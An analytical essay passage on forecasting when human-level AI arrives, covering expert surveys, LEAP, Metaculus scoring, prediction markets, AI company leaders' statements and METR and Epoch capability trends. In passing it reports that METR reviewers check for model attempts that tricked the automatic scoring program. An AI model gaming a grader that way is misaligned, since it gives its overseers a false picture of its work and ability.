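AI Impacts replies that 15% is normal or better for a survey like this. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but rates fall as the invitation list grows, and about 10% is typical for lists of more than 20,000. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions annoyed them. The median estimate of the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something similarly severe was 5%, both among all respondents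 and among those who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

That last check is a good answer to the reader, but it concerns extinction, not dates. Much of the public argument over the surveys has also been about extinction, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which objects to how the extinction questions are framed. People who expect HLMI late may still be less likely to respond, since someone who thinks it is a century away has little reason to spend 15 minutes on the future of AI progress, however vague the invitation. In 2024 the team gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did, far too few to settle the question.

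One measured bias made the survey's forecast slightly later than a representative sample would have given. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond, and they expected HLMI sooner than those who had studied in North America.

Who is invited to a survey can affect its results more than who replies. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes forecasters who were mostly junior AI professionals, with views common among people who work on AI safety. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Some of the difference between their 2030 date and the 2047 date from the 2023 survey of researchers arises because the forecasters answered later. The rest probably reflects who took part, since people who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to choose a career in AI safety. That doesn't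 make them wrong, but the headline "half of forecasters expect human-level AI by 2030" would mislead readers who didn't know who the forecasters were.

### What LEAP's median of 2050 implies

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) surveys the same people repeatedly, while AI Impacts draws a new sample each time. LEAP includes experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

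The panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, produced the median of 2050. That date is conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, on the same condition, experts gave a 25% chance to 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance to 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of such agreement, and their median year was 2047.

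News reports are likely to shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", which drops the condition. Multiplying each of the experts' figures by 80% puts it back:

| By the end of | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The conditional chance is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it reaches 62.5% roughly halfway between those years, in about 2057. The answers allow only a rough estimate for 2032. If the 20% for the years up to 2039 is spread evenly, about 10% falls before the end of 2032, or less if the experts think the next few years are the least likely.

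The correct way to combine the panellists' answers is to multiply each person's answers first and then take the median. Multiplying the group medians is an approximation. Suppose that three panellists give AGI chances of 60%, 80% and 95% before 2100, and chances of 20%, 50% and 90% that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives before 2100. Their overall chances for 2050 are 12%, 40% and 86%, with a median of 40%, the same as the product of the two medians. If the first two panellists swap their conditional chances, the medians of the separate answers are still 80% and 50%, but the overall chances become 30%, 16% and 86%, with a median of 30%. Multiplying the medians gives the exact result when the panellists most confident that AGI will come also expect it soonest, which is probably roughly true of LEAP.

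Panellists could also reach agreement well after the system is built, because it would take a lot of evidence to convince a majority of them that an AI outperforms very good professionals in every desk occupation. Some panellists may have added years to their forecasts to allow for this delay, while others may have ignored the wording and given the date when they expect the technology to exist.

Answers to another question in the same wave suggest that the strict test makes a difference. Panellists placed AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by how much they change society. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would by then rank at least as high as agriculture, a "technology of the millennium". That is well above the 20% for agreement on AGI by 2039, though the figures are not strictly comparable, since one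 is an average and the other comes from medians. Even so, many experts appear to think AI could remake society before most of the panel would call it AGI. The 35% figure is probably more useful to people planning for AI's effects.

LEAP's 2050 doesn't confirm the AI Impacts survey's 2047, even though the dates are close. LEAP's milestone should come sooner than HLMI because it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. LEAP's experts also answered two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress. If the two groups thought alike, LEAP's date would be clearly earlier. Either LEAP's experts are more sceptical than the researchers who publish at AI conferences, or the wait for agreement adds many years.

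### The AAAI survey asks about a method

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The question did not ask for a date, though sceptics often cite the result as evidence against early ones. A researcher could think that AGI needs one more major idea and expect it by 2029, or think that scaling will succeed but only in the 2050s. The answers also depend on what respondents counted as a current approach in 2025. Those who had in mind larger models trained on more text may not have been ruling out the reinforcement learning and agent software that have since driven much of the progress. The 76% is good evidence that most respondents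 did not think money and chips alone would be enough for AGI. A forecast would also require knowing how soon they expected the missing ideas and how much of the work of finding them AI might do.

### Expertise in AI and expertise in forecasting

Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Someone can know how to train a model without knowing how fast investment will grow or when a government will intervene, and few researchers have practice in estimating the probability of such things. Grace adds in the *FAQ* that the respondents' predictions differ so widely that individual predictions must be fairly inaccurate on average, although the combined forecast may still be good.

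Researchers' knowledge of their own areas offers a partial check on their forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they began working in it. At the same pace of progress, the median answer implied human-level performance in 19 years, not far from the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly. But human-level performance in one area is an easier target than HLMI, and the projection doesn't account for the acceleration that most respondents said they had seen.

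LEAP's superforecasters provide another check, because they have the forecasting skill that AI researchers may lack. If poor technique were making the experts' dates much too early or much too late, the superforecasters should have given a clearly different answer. They gave 2047, while the experts gave 2050. This suggests that poor technique isn't greatly distorting the experts' dates, but it doesn't amount to two independent confirmations of a date around 2050. Both groups work largely from the same public evidence, and neither has experience forecasting the arrival of a technology like this one.

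More broadly, Grace defends surveying researchers because policymakers have to guess about AI anyway. A decision to regulate a technology, or to rush it, depends on a view of the future, and the combined guess of thousands of informed people is often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. That is a sound reason to read the surveys, but it does not justify treating 2047 as accurate to within ten years. Grace herself calls the forecasts rough estimates.

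### Answers that go out of date

A survey records what people thought when they answered. The researchers who gave 2047 answered in October 2023, before AI agents could do a day's programming or prove new theorems. LEAP's eighth wave is much more recent, but it closed four months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

A survey's age matters less if experts change their minds slowly, and LEAP's results suggest that most do. LEAP asked the question about AI's impact by 2040 in its first wave, in summer 2025, and again in a later wave. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both, 74% moved by no more than one point on the ten-point scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The same people answered both times, so the increases reflect real changes of opinion. AI Impacts can't establish this because its surveys used separate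 samples.

AI has been improving faster than panellists expected. In the same wave, they forecast the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the best AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the Mythos preview, so most of the progress the panel expected by December had already happened. The median expert had also forecast that AI would not manage eight-hour tasks at that reliability until 2030. Most panellists probably gave their dates for AGI without having seen METR's result.

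## Reading forecasting platforms and company leaders

Metaculus forecasters can revise their answers on any day, so the site's forecasts can keep up with events better than surveys can. In July 2026, the median forecast for the first "weakly general" AI was 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. For the first "general" AI, which must also assemble a model car, the median was 8 November 2030, with the middle half between March 2028 and October 2036. By early December, the median for general AI was 15 April 2030, about seven months earlier than the July forecast.

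### How Metaculus combines its forecasters

Each forecaster draws a probability curve over possible dates. Metaculus keeps only the latest curve from each person, leaves out bots, and numbers the curves from oldest to newest. It then combines them, giving the nth curve a weight proportional to e^√n, and publishes the median of the combined curve.

If all 1,900 forecasts on the general AI question still count, the newest 44 carry about 40% of the weight and the newest 200 about 91%, while the older half carry almost none. A few dozen active users can therefore move the date, which keeps the forecast current but makes it depend on who updated that month. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of a question's lifetime. The general AI question opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199, so its forecasts last nearly 18 years.

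The closing date also affects the scoring. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, scores depend on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome. This rule is "proper", which means that forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus averages the score over the question's whole scheduled life and counts zero for any time left after an early answer. Without those zeros, forecasters could exploit the fact that a question about whether something will happen by a deadline can be answered early only if it happens.

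As a side effect, a correct forecast of AGI earns very few points. Suppose AGI arrives on 15 April 2030 and someone has forecast that date perfectly since early December 2026. Her forecast will have stood for 3.4 of the question's 179 years, so even the maximum score of 183 points shrinks to about 3.4. The median score on questions of this type is 14. She still has no reason to lie, but she has little reason to spend much time on her answer. She could also copy the community forecast, a strategy that Metaculus admits brings decent scores. For this reason, Metaculus often hides that forecast at the start of its tournaments, but it has been visible on the AGI questions for years.

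### From 2050 to 2030, with a detour

A user named Anthony (2020) posed the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. The early forecasts pointed to 2050. The later medians below come partly from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* and from Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

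| Date of reading | First "weakly general" AI | First "general" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Most of the fall came in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The researchers in that year's AI Impacts survey had hardly changed their date since 2016, so the Metaculus crowd reacted to the new language models sooner than the researchers did.

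Since 2023, Metaculus' median date for general AI has moved both earlier and later. In early 2025 it was 4 April 2030, eleven days from the latest median. It then moved later, and 80,000 Hours put it at 2033 in February 2026. The median for the easier milestone also moved later, to 23 June 2028 in the first half of 2026, but had moved earlier again by July.

The median forecast has returned to April 2030 after almost two years, which is a bigger change than it looks because the passing of time alone would have pushed the median later. In early 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates before 10 October 2026. Someone who kept that curve and removed only the part that had passed would now have a median of about 2033 or 2034. The April 2030 date therefore implies that forecasters have seen evidence that moved their estimates three or four years earlier, or that the people now updating their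 forecasts are more optimistic. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people unusually interested in AI, which would make its dates earlier than those of equally skilled forecasters in general.

### Two older exercises by superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They argued in teams for four months and won prizes for good explanations. To avoid waiting until 2100 to score anyone, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. People can therefore score well by predicting a consensus that is wrong.

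One question asked when an "advanced AI" would exist that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. 80,000 Hours treats this definition as identical to the one in the harder Metaculus question, but Hadshar points out that it is less demanding. It does not require a robot. The superforecasters' median was still 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts, and the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that such an AI would exist before 2035. On another question, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that AGI exists.

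The superforecasters' answers were somewhat inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but a 3% chance that this would happen before 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because the longer period includes the shorter one.

The XPT forecasts closed a month before ChatGPT came out, and some of the superforecasters' predictions about how much compute developers would use to train AI are already out of date. In spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave a median of 2047 for a more demanding milestone, assuming it is reached before 2100. The older date of 2060 is now mainly useful as a record of what forecasters thought in 2022.

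Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an exceptional record, gave very different numbers in January 2023. Its milestone was a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against someone in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts. The eight participants gave this an average chance of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Their median years averaged 2041, but two late answers, 2050 and 2060, raised that average, and the middle of the eight was 2038. In its previous published forecast, the group had given AGI only a 32% chance by late 2042.

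The two exercises were less than three months apart, and both relied on people with excellent forecasting records. The gap between 1% and 31% seems too large to be explained by either the different definitions or the release of ChatGPT between the two exercises. The Samotsvety forecasters had spent more time on AI. This may have made them better informed, or it may only mean that people who expected a lot from AI chose to take part. Their record doesn't show which is true, because it came mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that were answered within a year. On average, they gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2026, so its absence so far is little evidence against them.

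### What prediction markets add

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Markets penalize traders for being wrong, reward them for spotting other people's mistakes, and encourage them to read the contract's terms closely. On Manifold, which uses play money, the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* stood at 29% in March 2025. One trader bet against it because a single system would have to do everything, including the video game. Another refused to bet because "industry experts" would decide the result, and he thought they were biased.

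Long waits for payment distort the prices. Suppose that one contract pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2046 and another pays $1 if it doesn't. A trader who gives AGI a 40% chance by then sees a 60% chance that "no" will pay, but she would have to wait twenty years for the money. At 4% interest, that makes "no" worth only 27 cents to her today. The "yes" contract pays when AGI arrives, so if she expects that to take about ten years, "yes" is worth about 27 cents to her too. She will buy "yes" below 27 cents and "no" when "yes" costs more than 73 cents. Between those prices she has no reason to trade, so the market could show a probability of 30% or 70% without her correcting it.

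A trader who buys "yes" on AGI could sell early, but then her profit would depend on what other traders come to believe. AGI might also change the value of money. If she expects it to bring either ruin or great abundance, she has little use for a dollar paid on the day it arrives, and this pushes the price of "yes" below her real estimate of the probability.

Players prefer bets that pay out soon, even though play money earns no interest. The market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 drew 268 traders. A copy of the harder Metaculus question, which closes in 2100, had 23 traders in April 2026. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, which closes in 3000, had seven.

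A prediction market's copy of the Metaculus question gave an expected date of 2036, later than the 2033 median on Metaculus that February. But the market reports a mean, which a few very late dates can make years later, so its traders may not have been more sceptical than the Metaculus forecasters. Prediction markets are most useful for forecasting AGI when the contract ends within a year or two.

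### What the company leaders have said

| Speaker | When | Milestone | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" | Two to three years, so January 2027 to January 2028 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | A "legitimate AI researcher" | By 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | April 2026 | AGI | Very likely within five years, so by April 2031 |
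| Hassabis | June 2026 | AGI | Three to five years, so mid-2029 to mid-2031 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | Two to three years, so October 2028 to October 2029 |
| Altman | December 2026 | "On the eve of the singularity" | None |

Hassabis defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that his forecast for AGI shortened from three to five years in June to two to three years in October. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told the *Wall Street Journal*. The early end of his window moved eight months earlier on the calendar and the late end moved twenty, so the four months that passed explain only a small part of the change.

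Hassabis is less clear about what counts as AGI than about when he expects it. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes his "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity. Almost no human could pass this test, so if Hassabis requires it, his date is for a system well beyond an ordinary professional's abilities. Kanchwala also reports Amodei's prediction, which covers a period starting next month.

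Altman's latest statement, that the singularity is near, is the hardest to use as a forecast. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control, and it has no agreed threshold. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he made the statement on a podcast released on 6 December. In the same conversation, he said it was "hard to have a strong intuition" about how quickly models much smarter than people would achieve things. His colleague Greg Brockman thinks AGI is already here, so OpenAI's leaders do not share one forecast.

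### What insiders know and what they gain

The best reason to listen to company leaders is that they see models before the public does. They also know which training methods are working and how much compute they have ordered. 80,000 Hours judges that they have been among the most accurate forecasters of recent progress, though too optimistic. It thinks AGI will probably come later than they expect, perhaps by only a few years. But insiders see a new model just some months before the public does, so early access helps much more with a forecast for 2027 than with one for 2032.

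Early dates also help a company raise money, hire researchers who want to be there when human-level AI arrives, and win attention from customers and governments. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that Altman predicted, at an Amazon Web Services event in December, that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. His company will sell those models. Hassabis also runs the drug company Isomorphic Labs, which raised $2.1 billion in May.

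A leader can be sincere and still be a biased source, because people who doubt that AGI is possible rarely start companies to build it. McDowell (2026) recounts that Hassabis pitched DeepMind to investors in 2010 with the plan "Step one: Solve intelligence." Hassabis believed in the goal long before there was much evidence that it was near.

Company leaders also have an incentive not to predict powerful AI soon, because saying they will soon build something uncontrollable invites regulation. Hassabis opposes regulation for now, arguing that the technology is not well enough understood. Altman said on the podcast that governments would need to limit how fast AI may improve itself. Such limits could slow his own company, so his statement is hard to dismiss as salesmanship, although stressing a product's dangers also advertises its power.

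Changes in a leader's forecast are more informative than the date itself. Hassabis had much the same reasons to sound optimistic in April as in October, so those reasons do not easily explain why he changed his date. New results inside Google DeepMind or growing pressure to match his rivals might explain it.

### Why several early dates are not several pieces of evidence

Suppose a reader thinks that AGI is as likely as not to arrive by 2030, and that a company leader is twice as likely to predict this if it will happen as if it won't. If three leaders independently predict it, her probability should rise from 50% to 89%. If they are all responding to the same evidence, their predictions count as one, and her probability should rise only to 67%. If they would have made the same prediction whatever the evidence, it should stay at 50%.

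The company leaders' forecasts are much closer to one independent prediction than to three, because the leading companies train similar models by similar methods, compete for the same investors and staff, and follow one another's results. Their leaders also talk to each other in public, as Amodei and Hassabis did in January 2026 at a World Economic Forum session called "The Day After AGI". One interview can also lead to dozens of news articles, which makes the predictions seem more numerous than they are.

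Metaculus is not a separate check either. In October 2025, the page for the easier question showed forecasters a headline about the AI researcher Altman had promised. For the harder question, Metaculus now lists the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update among the "key factors". Eli Lifland, who co-wrote that update, also contributed to Samotsvety's 2023 forecast. Metaculus users are aware of the problem, and their list of factors also includes "The Act of forecasting changes the forecast itself".

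## Extrapolating measured trends in capability

Most of the measured evidence for early dates comes from two charts. One, from METR, tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete. The other, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmark results into a single score. Forecasters extend both trends to estimate when AI will reach human level.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. To measure task length, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that each task typically gets about four attempts. For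 the 29% of tasks without a valid timing, METR uses an expert's figure instead.

METR then gives the model six attempts at each task. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for attempts that tricked the scoring program. Longer tasks are generally harder for AI, so METR fits a curve relating success to length. For a task that takes a person t hours, the model's chance of success p follows

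log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α reflects the model's ability and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the length at which log₂ t equals α/β. At 80% the odds are four to one and the left side is log 4, about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore 1.39/β doublings shorter. With a β of 0.6, that makes it about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

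Nguyen and Fithian confirmed an earlier METR finding that a single β for all models predicts results better than a separate β for each. If β is the same for all models, the 50% and 80% horizons must double at the same pace, and METR does find very similar trends for the two.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the time an AI can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an AI has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, not an experienced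 employee.

### The doubling time depends on the tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) extended that trend and projected that AI would be able to complete month-long projects by the end of the decade.

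METR's January 2026 revision enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53. Many of the tasks it changed or removed were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The revision also changed the trend:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with old estimates for the earliest models |
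| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The trend line became steeper mainly because older models scored lower on the new tasks and newer ones scored higher. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The measured pace of progress since 2023 therefore depends partly on which tasks METR chose.

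METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

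### Models are outgrowing the tasks

METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the revised set that were eight hours or longer. METR's progress report for February 2026 already called the set "nearly saturated", meaning the best models succeeded at almost every task. When a model fails at very few tasks, each failure has a large effect on the estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to a METR note from March 2026, correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less. In May, METR labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

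The November update includes much longer tasks, which solves part of the problem. But Faisal reports that most of the human times for the new set are estimates. Timing several experts on the same month-long project would be slow and expensive, so the reliance on estimates will probably get worse as horizons grow.

Errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people affect the time horizons much more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis of METR's earlier data treating those figures as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the variation between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, all the horizons double and the doubling time stays the same.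 The doubling time would change only if the error grew with task length, for instance if METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

### From three hours to a month

The Mythos preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, or 54 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 5.75 times to reach a month. At four months per doubling, that would take 23 months, until spring 2028. At seven months per doubling, it would take 40 months, until autumn 2029.

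Other targets give very different dates. The 50% and 99% rows below assume that the same model had a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest METR considered measurable at the time.

| Task length | Success rate | Doublings needed | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working day (8 hours) | 80% | 1.4 | October 2026 | February 2027 |
| Working week (40 hours) | 80% | 3.7 | July 2027 | July 2028 |
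| Working month (167 hours) | 80% | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 80% | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Working month | 50% | 3.4 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| Working month | 99% | 11.2 | February 2030 | November 2032 |

The median LEAP expert expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success in 2030, about three years later than even the slow version of the trend implies.

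The 99% row is the least certain. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Under the 16-hour assumption, the fitted curve puts the 99% horizon at about four minutes, but there is little data to constrain that end of the curve. By this estimate, requiring 99% reliability instead of 80% delays the date when the horizon reaches a working month by about two years at the fast pace and three at the slow one.

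None of these dates is a forecast of AGI. A month-long horizon at 80% would mean that an AI usually succeeds at self-contained, month-long software projects that a program can score. No one knows what length of task, if any, would make an AI equivalent to an employee. Each time the required length doubles, the projected date moves four to seven months later.

### An index with no human mark on it

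Individual benchmarks last only one to three years before the best models score close to full marks, as Epoch AI notes. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks on one scale. If two models take both an old benchmark and a new one, and both score lower on the new one, their scores show how much harder it is. A third model that has taken only the new benchmark can then go on the same scale as models that took only the old one. Epoch AI does this for all the benchmarks at once, giving each a difficulty and each model an ability. Models score higher on the index if they do better on harder benchmarks.

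The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at medium effort, at 150. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. That record is 24 points above GPT-5's medium-effort score and came 15 months after GPT-5's release, which works out to about 19 points a year. That rate slightly overstates the recent pace because GPT-5 scored higher at high effort.

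At 14 points a year, the index would reach about 260 by the end of 2032. Nobody knows whether 260 is above or below human level, because the index compares models only with one another. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this approach lets Epoch AI combine so many benchmarks, while METR can express its results in human hours because it times people on every task it can. Epoch AI could place people on the index by having them take the benchmarks, but a person and a model with the same score might still fail at different things. Hong's trial is a reason for caution, because the two models at the top of the index both fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff.

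Equal steps on the index may not be equal steps in ability either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The spacing comes from the statistical model, so a straight line on the index is not evidence that AI's abilities are growing steadily. The index is most useful for seeing whether a new model is ahead of or behind the recent trend.

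### Which part of the past to extend

Starting the trend line in 2019, 2023 or 2024 gives three different dates for the same target. On METR's new tasks, the 80% working month arrives in June 2029, May 2028 or about the start of October 2027. (The June date is earlier than the September 2029 in the table because METR rounds 196 days up to seven months.)

The argument for fitting the trend only to recent models is that developers now use far more reinforcement learning in training, so the pace of progress in 2020 is a poor guide to the pace in 2027. But a short period contains few models, so a few unusual ones can change the slope. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Five months later, METR's trend line from 2024 onwards gave a doubling time of 109 days on the old tasks and 89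 days on the new ones.

Part of the speed-up may also come from how the chart measures difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking thirty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of that easier range between 2023 and early 2025. A trend line that starts in that range will look steeper than the underlying progress, but growth has continued beyond half an hour, and this effect cannot explain that later growth.

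Progress has so far been faster than the original trend. The best model of early 2025 had a horizon of about an hour, and doubling every seven months would have brought it to about six hours by September 2026. The reported figure for GPT-6 Astra, released that month, is about 40 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, also extended the trend in her January 2026 forecasts. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours and her 80th percentile was about 40. The tasks changed in between, so these comparisons are rough, but the new tasks alone can't easily explain the gap between six hours and 40.

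### Faster or slower than exponential

Doubling at a steady pace is exponential growth. METR compared an exponential curve with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which steepens faster than an exponential. The exponential matched the results of models released up to March 2025 much better than either. METR did not fit an S-curve, which rises exponentially and then levels off, because the data showed no slowing. An S-curve looks exponential until it starts to bend, so the absence of slowing is weak evidence about how much further the trend will go.

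The main argument for faster growth is that AI now helps to build its successors. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, the 80% working month would arrive in November 2027 instead of April 2028. Infinitely many doublings would also fit into 40 months, making the horizon infinite in September 2029. This is best read as a sign that the formula has broken down or that task length has stopped limiting the AI. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the faster progress METR measured at Anthropic (2026) compounds, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

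*METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after the January revision, instead expected growth to slow from 2026 or 2027. It found horizons growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and attributed much of the increase to developers rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. Once that training takes up a sizeable share of their computing budgets, it can grow only as fast as the budgets do. Tenfold a year is one doubling every 3.6 months, the same pace as reported in November, so neither the slowdown nor a clear acceleration had appeared by then.

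### Clean tasks and real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a definite right answer. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares AI time horizons on work that employees give to AI with estimates for the same models based on METR's chart. The data on employees' work came from Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At 80% success, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. The estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

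If real work lagged by a constant factor of 33, it would be about five doublings behind. The date when the 80% horizon reaches a working month would then move from April 2028 to December 2029 at the fast pace, and from September 2029 to August 2032 at the slow one. Naam thinks the delay will be longer, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizons. If the gap widens, the METR trend will be a poor guide to real work at any date.

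The gap may not be widening so fast. Naam had no METR measurements for these models and converted their ECI scores into horizons instead. Four months is also a short period, and employees may hand over harder work as the models improve, which would hold the success rate down. The gap also looks smaller at lower reliability. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. Their 50% horizon is therefore probably not far from two hours, even though their 80% horizon is only minutes.

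This gradual decline suggests that length is only one of the things that make real work hard. The kind of task also matters a great deal. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

METR's November update also tested models on tasks that need judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR does rate newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, but two ratings are too few to extrapolate from.

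### Software and everything else

Developers have concentrated on the fields where the trends look best. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. It cautions that progress may not have sped up elsewhere. Training aimed at benchmarks can also raise scores more than it improves ability at similar work outside the test.

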